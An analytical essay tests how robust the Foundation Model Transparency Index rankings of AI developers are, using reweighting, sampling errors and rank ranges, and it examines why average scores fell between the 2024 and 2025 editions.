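Both swaps disappear if the average includes the four small groups that the chart omits. Google then leads by 41.8% to 40.4% and DeepSeek by 34.8% to 29.4%. DeepSeek earned five of its 32 points in those groups, while Meta earned none. So the chart is not good evidence that equal group weights would reorder the companies, although it does show that small changes can reorder them.

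Two of those five DeepSeek points are also debatable. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company earned them for describing its data processing methods and their purpose. Its answer covered removing personal information and filtering out hate speech, spam and similar material. The scorers' justification covers only pre-training, although the methods indicator requires all the methods. Anthropic scored 0 on that indicator, partly because its list might have been incomplete. DeepSeek's answer is more specific than Anthropic's, so the different scores may be fair. But if the team had been equally strict on both indicators, DeepSeek would have had 30 points and finished behind Meta.

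Designers can also drop one whole group at a time. This reverses three pairs of neighbours in the 2025 ranking:

- Without compute, AI21 Labs passes Writer, 64 points to 63.
- Without post-deployment monitoring, or without downstream mitigations, DeepSeek passes OpenAI, 32 to 30.
- Without compute, data processing or training methods, Meta passes DeepSeek by one point.

Changing how scores are combined has a larger effect. With a geometric mean of the three domains, Google comes fourth, Amazon fifth and Anthropic sixth, while OpenAI drops from seventh to tenth because it earned only one upstream point. Companies move by one place on average. Averaging the 15 larger groups instead moves them by an average of 0.4 places.

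Anthropic beat DeepSeek 46 to 32 overall but scored lower upstream, where it earned only 3 of the 34 points to DeepSeek's 11. Anthropic's 3 points were for its data acquisition methods, its web crawler and its notices to users. The paper's chart shows 7 of DeepSeek's upstream points, and the other 4 follow from the small groups and the paper's domain statistics.

The upstream weight at which the two companies tie follows from their domain scores. Let *w* be the weight of the upstream domain, and let the other two domains share the rest in their present proportions. Then

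Anthropic = *w* × 3/34 + (1 − *w*) × 43/66

DeepSeek = *w* × 11/34 + (1 − *w*) × 21/66

The two are equal when *w* is 0.586, so upstream disclosure would have to make up about 59% of the total, instead of 34%, for DeepSeek to draw level. Using 7 upstream points for DeepSeek, with the rest of its score unchanged, would raise the threshold to 74%, so the exact domain scores matter.

Few people designing a general index would choose an upstream weight of 59%, but a researcher using the index to study training data and compute might. For that researcher, DeepSeek is the more transparent company. Google would pass Anthropic at a lower upstream weight of 51%.

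OpenAI's position is much less secure. It finished three points ahead of DeepSeek, and the two would swap places if the upstream domain made up just over 40% of the total. Meta would pass DeepSeek if the downstream domain made up slightly more than 40% of the total instead of 36%.

In the first edition, in 2023, Meta beat Hugging Face by 54 points to 53, although Hugging Face earned 21 of the 32 upstream points and Meta earned 14. Raising the upstream weight from 32% to just over 35% would have put Hugging Face first. Replacing three other questions with upstream ones could have produced that weight, so Meta's first place depended on a very small design decision. IBM's first place in 2025 does not depend on the domain weights, because IBM led in all three domains.

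*Ratings and Rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) found that correlations between an index's components usually prevent designers from giving each component its intended importance by adjusting the weights alone. The problem is modest in the FMTI. The upstream domain has 34% of the points and accounts for 40% of the variance in the 2025 totals, while the model domain accounts for 26% of the variance and downstream for 34% (calculated from each domain's covariance with the total).

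### Comparing companies indicator by indicator

Varying the domain weights is a coarse test because it treats all the indicators in a domain alike. A finer test compares two companies using only the indicators on which their scores differ. Indicators on which they score the same can't affect which company is ahead, whatever their weights.

Wan and colleagues publish the share of matching scores for all 78 pairs of companies. If two companies differ on *n* indicators and the leader is *g* points ahead, the leader wins (*n* + *g*)/2 of them and loses (*n* − *g*)/2. Anthropic and OpenAI match on 85 indicators and differ on 15. Anthropic is 11 points ahead, so it wins 13 of those and loses 2 (the bug bounty and the data retention policy). Google and Amazon differ on 18 indicators, and Google wins 10 and loses 8.

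OpenAI would pass Anthropic only if the two indicators on which it scores higher had, on average, more than 6.5 times the weight of the 13 on which Anthropic scores higher. Amazon would pass Google if the eight indicators on which it scores higher had, on average, more than 1.25 times the weight of Google's ten.

The formula also confirms that Anthropic's total is 46, not 43, the other figure in the paper. The number of indicators on which two companies differ and the gap between their totals must both be odd or both be even. With 43 points, Anthropic would lead OpenAI by 8 and differ from it on 15 indicators, which is impossible.

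Random weights test more generally how secure a lead is. The last column of the table gives the share of all possible sets of indicator weights that would reverse the order of each pair, treating every set as equally likely (calculated from the published matches and totals).

| Leader and follower | Gap | Leader wins | Leader loses | Weightings that reverse them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 23 | 25 | 2 | below 0.1% |
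| Writer, AI21 Labs | 6 | 23 | 17 | 17% |
| AI21 Labs, Anthropic | 20 | 28 | 8 | below 0.1% |
| Anthropic, Google | 5 | 14 | 9 | 14% |
| Google, Amazon | 2 | 10 | 8 | 31% |
| Amazon, OpenAI | 4 | 13 | 9 | 19% |
| OpenAI, DeepSeek | 3 | 25 | 22 | 33% |
| DeepSeek, Meta | 1 | 15 | 14 | 43% |
| Meta, Alibaba | 5 | 15 | 10 | 15% |
| Alibaba, Mistral | 8 | 15 | 7 | 4% |
| Mistral, Midjourney | 4 | 9 | 5 | 13% |
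| Anthropic, OpenAI | 11 | 13 | 2 | below 0.1% |

Many of these weightings are extreme, with some indicators counting dozens of times as much as others, so the percentages overstate how often sensible designers would disagree. The percentages are more useful for comparing pairs of companies. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is about half the size of AI21 Labs' lead over Anthropic, but it is also very hard to reverse because OpenAI discloses almost nothing that Anthropic doesn't.

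Companies with similar totals can also be transparent about very different things. OpenAI and DeepSeek are three points apart but differ on 47 indicators. Calling them about equally transparent would mislead almost everyone, since OpenAI scores far higher on risks and safeguards, and DeepSeek on how it made the model.

### If the team had asked other questions

Reweighting still uses the same 100 questions. The team could have asked others, and in 2025 it wrote 55 new ones. One way to allow for this is to treat the indicators as a random sample of the questions the team might have asked.

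For a pair of companies, each indicator then contributes +1 if only the leader earned the point, −1 if only the follower did and 0 if they match. The gap *g* is the sum of these 100 numbers. If the leader wins *a* indicators and loses *b*, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary from one sample of questions to another, is

SE = √(*a* + *b* − *g*²/100)

For Google and Amazon the standard error is √(18 − 0.04), or 4.2 points, so Google's two-point lead is about half a standard error. If Google's true average lead over the whole pool were two points, a new set of 100 questions would put Amazon ahead about 28% of the time and produce a tie another 8% (using a normal approximation). For Anthropic and OpenAI the standard error is √(15 − 1.21), or 3.7 points. Anthropic's lead is about three times that, so a new set of questions would almost never reverse it.

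The choice of questions creates more uncertainty than disagreement between scorers does. Scorer disagreement gave a standard deviation of about 2.3 points for the gap between two companies. Between neighbours in the 2025 ranking, only IBM's lead over Writer and AI21 Labs' lead over Anthropic exceed two standard errors.

The sampling assumption isn't literally true, because the team chose the indicators to cover the supply chain rather than drawing them at random. A reader who only wants to know how many of these 100 facts a company disclosed doesn't need a sampling error.

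Most readers, though, want to know about transparency in general. When a newspaper reports that Google is more transparent than Amazon, it is making that broader claim, and the 100 questions are evidence for it. The standard error is a reasonable rough guide to how strongly they support it.

The formula treats the indicators as independent draws, which could make the estimated error too large, because any list the team wrote would probably have about a third of its questions in each domain, and such lists vary less than random samples. The estimate could also be too small, because questions come in clusters. A team that decides to cover compute will write several compute questions, and a company that refuses to answer one will often refuse the others.

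Clustering can be the more serious problem. If the team had sampled whole groups of indicators instead of single ones, the standard error of the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI would hardly change, rising from 3.7 points to 3.9. For Anthropic and DeepSeek, it would rise from 6.8 to about 10, because Anthropic's advantages are concentrated in some groups and DeepSeek's in others. Anthropic's 14-point lead over DeepSeek would then be only 1.4 standard errors, which fits the earlier result that a large enough upstream weight reverses their order.

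The table gives two ranges of ranks for each company. The first covers every set of domain weights that gives each domain at least 20% of the total. The second uses the sampling errors for single indicators. In the second range, a company's best rank assumes that it overtakes every company less than two standard errors ahead, and its worst rank assumes that every company less than two standard errors behind overtakes it.

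| Developer | Score | Published rank | Range across domain weights | Range with sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Writer | 72 | 2 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 3 | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 4 | 4–6 | 4–6 |
| Google | 41 | 5 | 4–6 | 4–9 |
| Amazon | 39 | 6 | 5–7 | 4–9 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | 6–10 | 5–10 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 8 | 5–9 | 5–10 |
| Meta | 31 | 9 | 8–9 | 5–10 |
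| Alibaba | 26 | 10 | 9–10 | 7–11 |
| Mistral | 18 | 11 | 11 | 10–13 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 12= | 12–13 | 11–13 |
| xAI | 14 | 12= | 12–13 | 11–13 |

The ranges are approximate. With 78 pairs to compare, one or two could pass the two-error test by chance, and sampling by group would widen some ranges. The ranges also leave out scorer error, missing evidence and the choice of flagship model, which a full analysis would vary at the same time.

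### Comparing the ranking with another index

All these tests reuse the FMTI team's scores, so they can't detect a mistake that affects the whole index. A separate index sometimes can. The best candidate is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), whose December edition grades seven of the same companies. Its evidence extends to 8 November 2025, only a couple of months after most of the FMTI's.

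The institute's expert panel graded Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind C+ or C, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in the D range. The FMTI ranks the same three companies highest among these seven. If the two rankings were unrelated, this would have a 1 in 35 chance of happening.

The match comes from particular parts of the FMTI. Pairing each of the three better-graded companies with each of the other four gives 12 pairs. The table shows in how many of these pairs the better-graded company also has the higher FMTI score (calculated from the domain scores).

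| FMTI score used | Pairs that agree with the safety grades |
|---|---|
| Total | 12 of 12 |
| Upstream | 4 of 12, with one tie |
| Model | 10 of 12 |
| Downstream | 12 of 12 |

This pattern makes sense because a safety panel also grades downstream matters such as safeguards and incident reporting. Upstream openness is less related to safety, since a company can disclose its data sources or water use without being careful about dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek, for example, has the highest upstream score of the seven and a low safety grade. The agreement is some evidence that the FMTI's downstream scores reflect real differences between companies, but it offers little support for the upstream scores.

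Even the downstream agreement is a limited check. Both projects rely heavily on what companies publish, so a company that describes its safety work well could do well in both while doing little safety work. Both sets of scorers also know the companies' reputations. The total agrees on all 12 pairs only because OpenAI finished three points ahead of DeepSeek, a lead that often reverses in the reweighting tests.

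Disagreement would be harder to interpret. The safety panel judges conduct, while the FMTI scores only disclosure, so a company that openly admitted to weak safeguards should score well on transparency and badly on safety. Before treating a conflict as an error, a reader would have to check whether the two indices measured the same thing, assessed the same model and used evidence from the same date. The *AI Transparency Atlas*, which gave xAI about 80%, differs from the FMTI on at least two of these points.

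The biggest gap in this comparison is that the Future of Life Institute didn't grade IBM, Writer or AI21 Labs, so its index can't confirm the FMTI's three highest scores. A more useful comparison would come from a second team that wrote its own transparency questions and scored all 13 companies without seeing the FMTI's results. For now, the safety index's separate grades for information sharing are a closer match to the FMTI than its overall grades.

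### Bands or rank ranges

The index's makers already use bands informally. Wan and colleagues divide the 2025 companies into a top group of three averaging 78 points, a middle group of seven averaging 36 and a bottom group of three averaging 15. In 2023, Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave the highest scores as a range, from 47 to 54, which summarized that edition better than naming a winner by one point.

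The 2025 groups hold up fairly well. The gap between the top and middle groups, from AI21 Labs at 66 to Anthropic at 46, is 3.5 standard errors. The gap between the middle and bottom groups, from Alibaba at 26 to Mistral at 18, is only 1.7 standard errors, so that division is less certain. IBM should be in its own group, since its lead over Writer is nearly five standard errors.

However, bands create a problem at their edges. If the border were at 20 points, a company with 19 would have a strong reason to argue over a single indicator, and readers would see a large difference between it and a company with 20. Bands also hide differences that the evidence supports. Anthropic and OpenAI are both in the middle group, but Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is among the most secure in the index.

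Rank ranges avoid sharp cutoffs and are easy to read. The index could print "Google, 41 points, rank 4 to 9" and "Amazon, 39 points, rank 4 to 9". The identical ranges would immediately show readers that they shouldn't make much of the two-point difference. The team should calculate the ranges using the full procedure, and fix the options and their probabilities before anyone sees the scores. Otherwise it could choose the options that keep a favoured result stable.

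Two companies' ranges can overlap even when a direct comparison clearly separates them, as with OpenAI (5 to 10) and Anthropic (4 to 6). The index should therefore also publish a table showing, for each pair of companies, how many indicators each one wins against the other. Journalists could use it to check a claim like "Google beats Amazon" before printing it.

Bands are still more practical for headlines, because few news stories have room for 13 ranges. The team could place borders only where the gap between neighbouring scores exceeds two standard errors. In 2025 that would give three bands: IBM alone, then Writer and AI21 Labs, then everyone else. The last band would run from 46 points down to 14, grouping Anthropic with xAI despite the large difference in their scores. That is a good reason to print the rank range next to each company's name and use the bands only to summarise.

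## Comparing scores across editions

The average FMTI score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, and Stanford HAI announced that transparency had declined. But the two averages come from different questions about different companies. Between the editions:

- the team replaced or altered 91 of the 100 indicators;
- five developers left the index and four joined;
- the team wrote six of the 13 evidence files, whereas companies had written all 14 the year before;
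- all nine returning companies had a new flagship model;
- companies disclosed more about some subjects and less about others.

Only the last of these is a change in what companies disclose. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that all five may have contributed to the fall, and the published figures are enough to separate some of their effects.

### The same nine companies

The simplest correction is to compare only the companies scored in both years. Wan and colleagues don't give AI21 Labs' 2024 score in their text, but The Decoder's *AI companies make progress on AI transparency but sensitive issues remain shrouded* reports that it rose from 25 to 75 that year, which matches the 50-point gain in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

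| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Mean | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

The nine companies' average fell by about six points, roughly a third of the overall drop of 17.2. The rest came from changes in which companies were scored. The five departing developers had averaged 62.6, and losing them lowered the mean by 2.6 points. The four newcomers averaged 21.5 and lowered it by another 8.5 (calculated from the published totals). The team wrote all four newcomers' files, so missing evidence may account for some of that 8.5-point drop.

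By contrast, the indicators didn't change between 2023 and 2024, and the eight developers scored in both years gained an average of 19 points, almost as much as the headline increase of 21.

Even the six-point fall is weak evidence of a general trend. The nine companies' changes range from −37 to +31, so their average has a standard error of 6.9 points. Without Mistral, which switched from an open flagship to a closed one, the average would have fallen by only 2.3 points. But seven of the nine companies scored lower, and the group's median fell from 55 to 41. Large gains at IBM and Writer kept the average from falling as far.

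The clearest change is that the companies moved apart. The standard deviation of their scores rose from 10 points to 24.

### Harder questions and easier ones

The 2025 redesign made some topics easier, so its stricter criteria may not fully explain the remaining fall. The table compares four topics that appear in both editions. The figures for the nine returning companies are calculated from the paper's percentages. The 2024 figures cover all 14 developers, so the comparison is approximate.

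| Topic | 2024, all 14 | 2025, all 13 | 2025, the nine returning | What the team did to the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 89% | 40% | 44% | Made them stricter and added train-test overlap |
| Compute | 51% | 26% | 30% | Kept them largely the same |
| Model mitigations | 31% | 37% | 51% | Rewrote most of them |
| Impact | 15% | 29% | 38% | Replaced all but one |

Capabilities scores probably fell largely because the criteria changed, since companies are unlikely to have stopped describing what their models can do. The new criteria also raised impact scores. The old indicators required facts that almost no company disclosed, such as the market sectors a model affected, while the new ones cover more accessible facts, such as which products use the model.

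The compute scores are the best evidence of a real decline because the compute questions changed least. IBM and Writer earned 18 of the 24 compute points that the nine companies received in 2025. The other seven earned 6 of a possible 63, or just under 10%.

A stricter test would use only the nine indicators that Wan and colleagues count as identical in all three editions. They don't list all nine or publish a score for them, but they name two, which cover the company's own products that use the model and the behaviours it permits or prohibits in the model. Others may include data size and training hardware, which they give as examples of lost disclosures. Anyone could calculate the score by matching the old and new specifications and using the scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index repository.

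That result would still be very imprecise for any one company. Each of the nine indicators is worth 11 points on a 100-point scale. A company that lost two and gained one would fall by 11 points, with a standard error of 19 if the nine are treated as a sample of possible questions. The nine also aren't a representative sample, since they can't include subjects that were new in 2025, such as synthetic data.

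### Disclosures that disappeared

Individual answers are more informative. If a company published a figure in 2024 and nothing in 2025, stricter wording can't explain the lost point, because publishing nothing would have failed the old criterion too. Wan and colleagues give several examples.

| Company and subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs, data size | 1.2 trillion tokens | Nothing |
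| AI21 Labs, training compute | 6.00 × 10²³ FLOPs | Nothing |
| AI21 Labs, energy | 570,000–760,000 kWh | A reference to its providers' sustainability programmes |
| OpenAI, compute provider | Microsoft Azure | Nothing |
| OpenAI, enforcing its usage policy | Human reviewers and automated classifiers, with warnings, suspensions and bans | A statement that the model can refuse to call the image generator |
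| Amazon, model versions | Version labels, notice of new releases and time to migrate | A statement that it does not disclose its protocol |
| Meta, behaviours to prevent | Three categories of risk, with examples | Nothing |

Data size is the clearest case because its requirements are essentially the same in the 2024 notes, reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024), and the 2025 notes. According to the same file, AI21 Labs first disclosed the 1.2 trillion tokens as part of the 2024 index. The company then didn't publish a figure for its next model.

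AI21 Labs gained six compute points between 2023 and 2024, so it had at least six of the seven available in 2024. In 2025 it earned two of nine. It evidently could measure compute, energy and carbon, at least for the older model, because it had produced figures for them a year earlier.

AI21 became more secretive about some things, but it made the weights of Jamba 1.6 public, whereas its 2024 flagship, Jurassic-2, was closed. In Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report*, the company states that it uses public data, licensed data, model-generated data and, with users' permission, data from its own products. It earned 11 of the 12 points for data acquisition. The company discloses a fair amount about where its data came from, but not how much data it used.

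OpenAI's missing compute provider is a smaller loss of information. It matters mainly because naming a provider is so easy.

Meta's losses were broader. Stanford HAI notes that it released no technical report for Llama 4. Its 2024 answer on behaviours had come from the Llama 2 report. Meta also stopped disclosing its instructions to data workers, its training stages and the objective of each stage. Its total fell by 29 points from 2024. One passage in the 2025 paper gives the drop as 23 points, but that is the drop since 2023.

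IBM and Writer, by contrast, raised their scores. IBM gained 12 upstream points, 6 model points and 13 downstream points, while 11 of Writer's 16 extra points were downstream. In 2024, Writer newly disclosed compute of 8.2 × 10²³ FLOPs and energy use of 812 megawatt-hours. In 2025, it earned every compute point again, for a new model. AI21 Labs sells to businesses, as IBM and Writer do, and is a startup like Writer, so its lack of disclosure looks more like a choice than a result of market pressure.

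Part of IBM's gain may come from knowing how to answer. Wan and colleagues observe that almost all its disclosures follow the format of the new sample answers. But IBM also had to disclose the actual numbers, which it couldn't have done by following the format alone.

### How Meta and OpenAI went from first to last

Six companies have appeared in every edition. Meta and OpenAI were first and second among them in 2023, and last and second-to-last in 2025.

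| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Mean | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |

The reversal happened in two stages. In 2024 the others narrowed the gap. OpenAI's lead over Amazon shrank from 36 points in 2023 to 8, even though OpenAI's own score rose by a point. Then in 2025 Meta and OpenAI fell much further than the other four, and Amazon passed them both.

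The second stage looks more sudden than it was because of when the scored models were released. In 2024 the team scored Meta on Llama 2 and OpenAI on GPT-4, the same models as in 2023. The 2024 scores therefore reflect how the companies documented models released in 2023. The 2025 scores are for Llama 4 and o3, so the one-year drop covers about two years of change in the companies' documentation.

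The redesign probably contributed too. It merged five indicators on a model's basic properties into one, so a company could lose four points without withholding anything new. Meta lost 13 of its 29 points in the model domain, but the published totals don't show how many of those were due to the merger.

Wan and colleagues link the lost disclosures to the field's move from research to a commercial market. This is plausible for Meta and OpenAI, which have more to lose from helping competitors than they did in 2023, but it doesn't explain IBM and Writer, which are also commercial companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information about a model than consumers do. That would fit IBM and Writer, but with so few companies it is hard to separate the effect of customers' demands from that of management's preferences.

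In 2025, Anthropic answered 27 indicators by stating that the information was proprietary, while Google acknowledged not disclosing 30 and Amazon 33. If all of these scored 0, deliberate nondisclosure accounts for about half of each company's missing points. Google's reasons included data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in training data, and the lack of a standard method for reporting environmental effects. There is no comparable count for 2024, when companies often left such answers blank, so we can't tell from these numbers whether refusals have become more common.

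The team could test how much the new questions affected scores by scoring the 2024 evidence for GPT-4 and Llama 2 against the 2025 indicators. The new questions would explain OpenAI's whole fall if GPT-4 got about 35 points, and none of it if GPT-4 got 49. The 2024 reports answer the old questions, so the scorers would also have to search the original documentation.

### Linking one edition to the next

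Other indices have faced the same problem. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* points out that the Human Development Index changed several times in the 1990s and 2000s, largely in response to academic criticism, and is still one of the most trusted measures of its kind.

The biggest revision to the Human Development Index came in 2010, when the United Nations Development Programme replaced the education and income measures and adopted the geometric mean. In that year's report, the agency also recalculated the index back to 1980. It tells readers to use its recalculated tables to follow a country over time, rather than compare scores from old reports.

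The FMTI team can't copy this exactly. Life expectancy in 1980 is still on record, but a company's 2024 report contains little about synthetic data because the 2024 index didn't ask about it. Scoring that report on the new indicators would treat the company as having refused to answer a question it was never asked. Scoring 2025 reports on questions dropped that year, such as the copyright status of training data, would create the same problem. The team therefore needs to collect answers to both the old and new questions in the year it changes them.

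In a hypothetical example, the index adopts new indicators in year 2, and the team scores the same four companies under both the old and new sets.

| Company | Old indicators, year 2 | New indicators, year 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 78 | −2 |
| B | 60 | 42 | −18 |
| C | 50 | 34 | −16 |
| D | 30 | 22 | −8 |
| Mean | 55 | 44 | −11 |

The companies' disclosures are identical in both columns, so the 11-point difference comes entirely from the questions. Suppose that the same four companies averaged 61 under the old indicators in year 1 and 48 under the new ones in year 3. To put year 1 on the new scale, the team adds the difference between the two year 2 means:

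linked year 1 = 61 + (44 − 55) = 50

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old indicators | 61 | 55 | |
| New indicators | | 44 | 48 |
| Linked series | 50 | 44 | 48 |

Without the link, the headline score would appear to fall from 61 to 44. The linked series shows a fall of 6 points followed by a recovery of 4. Each change is measured on a single set of questions, so neither depends on the size of the 11-point adjustment.

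The method assumes that a point means the same on both scales. The team could use a ratio instead, which would put year 1 at 61 × 44/55, or 48.8. The two results are close here, but they would diverge if the scales differed more.

A linked average is also much safer than a linked score for one company. Subtracting 11 points from company A's old score would be wrong by 9 points, because the new questions lowered its score by only 2. Each company needs its own pair of scores, and the series for any company that the team didn't score twice should show a gap.

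Double scoring takes a lot of work but is feasible. Scoring all 13 companies on the 91 old indicators that changed would have added 1,183 company-indicator pairs to the 1,300 in the 2025 edition. Scoring only five companies would have added 455. The sample should include high and low scorers, since new criteria can affect them very differently. If the four companies in the example were a random sample of the 13, the 11-point adjustment would have a standard error of about 3 points.

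A permanent core of indicators would take less work. With 36 indicators spread across the three domains, a company's core score would have half the sampling error it has with nine. The team could report the core score next to the full one and rewrite the other 64 indicators as the technology changes. Companies would learn which indicators were permanent and might concentrate on them, so the team would occasionally need to replace some, with a year of double scoring each time. The core should also leave out indicators that every company already satisfies, because scores on those can't rise.

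None of this corrects for changes in which companies are scored. To address that, the team should publish the average for returning companies beside the overall average. In 2025, it would have reported a fall from 55 to 49 for returning companies and from 58 to 41 overall.

Charts that cover all three editions also need a clear break between 2024 and 2025, with a note on what changed. The team called the 2023 edition version 1.0 and the 2024 edition, which used the same indicators, version 1.1. By that logic, the 2025 edition is version 2.0. Printing the version number beside every score would show readers that the scale had changed.
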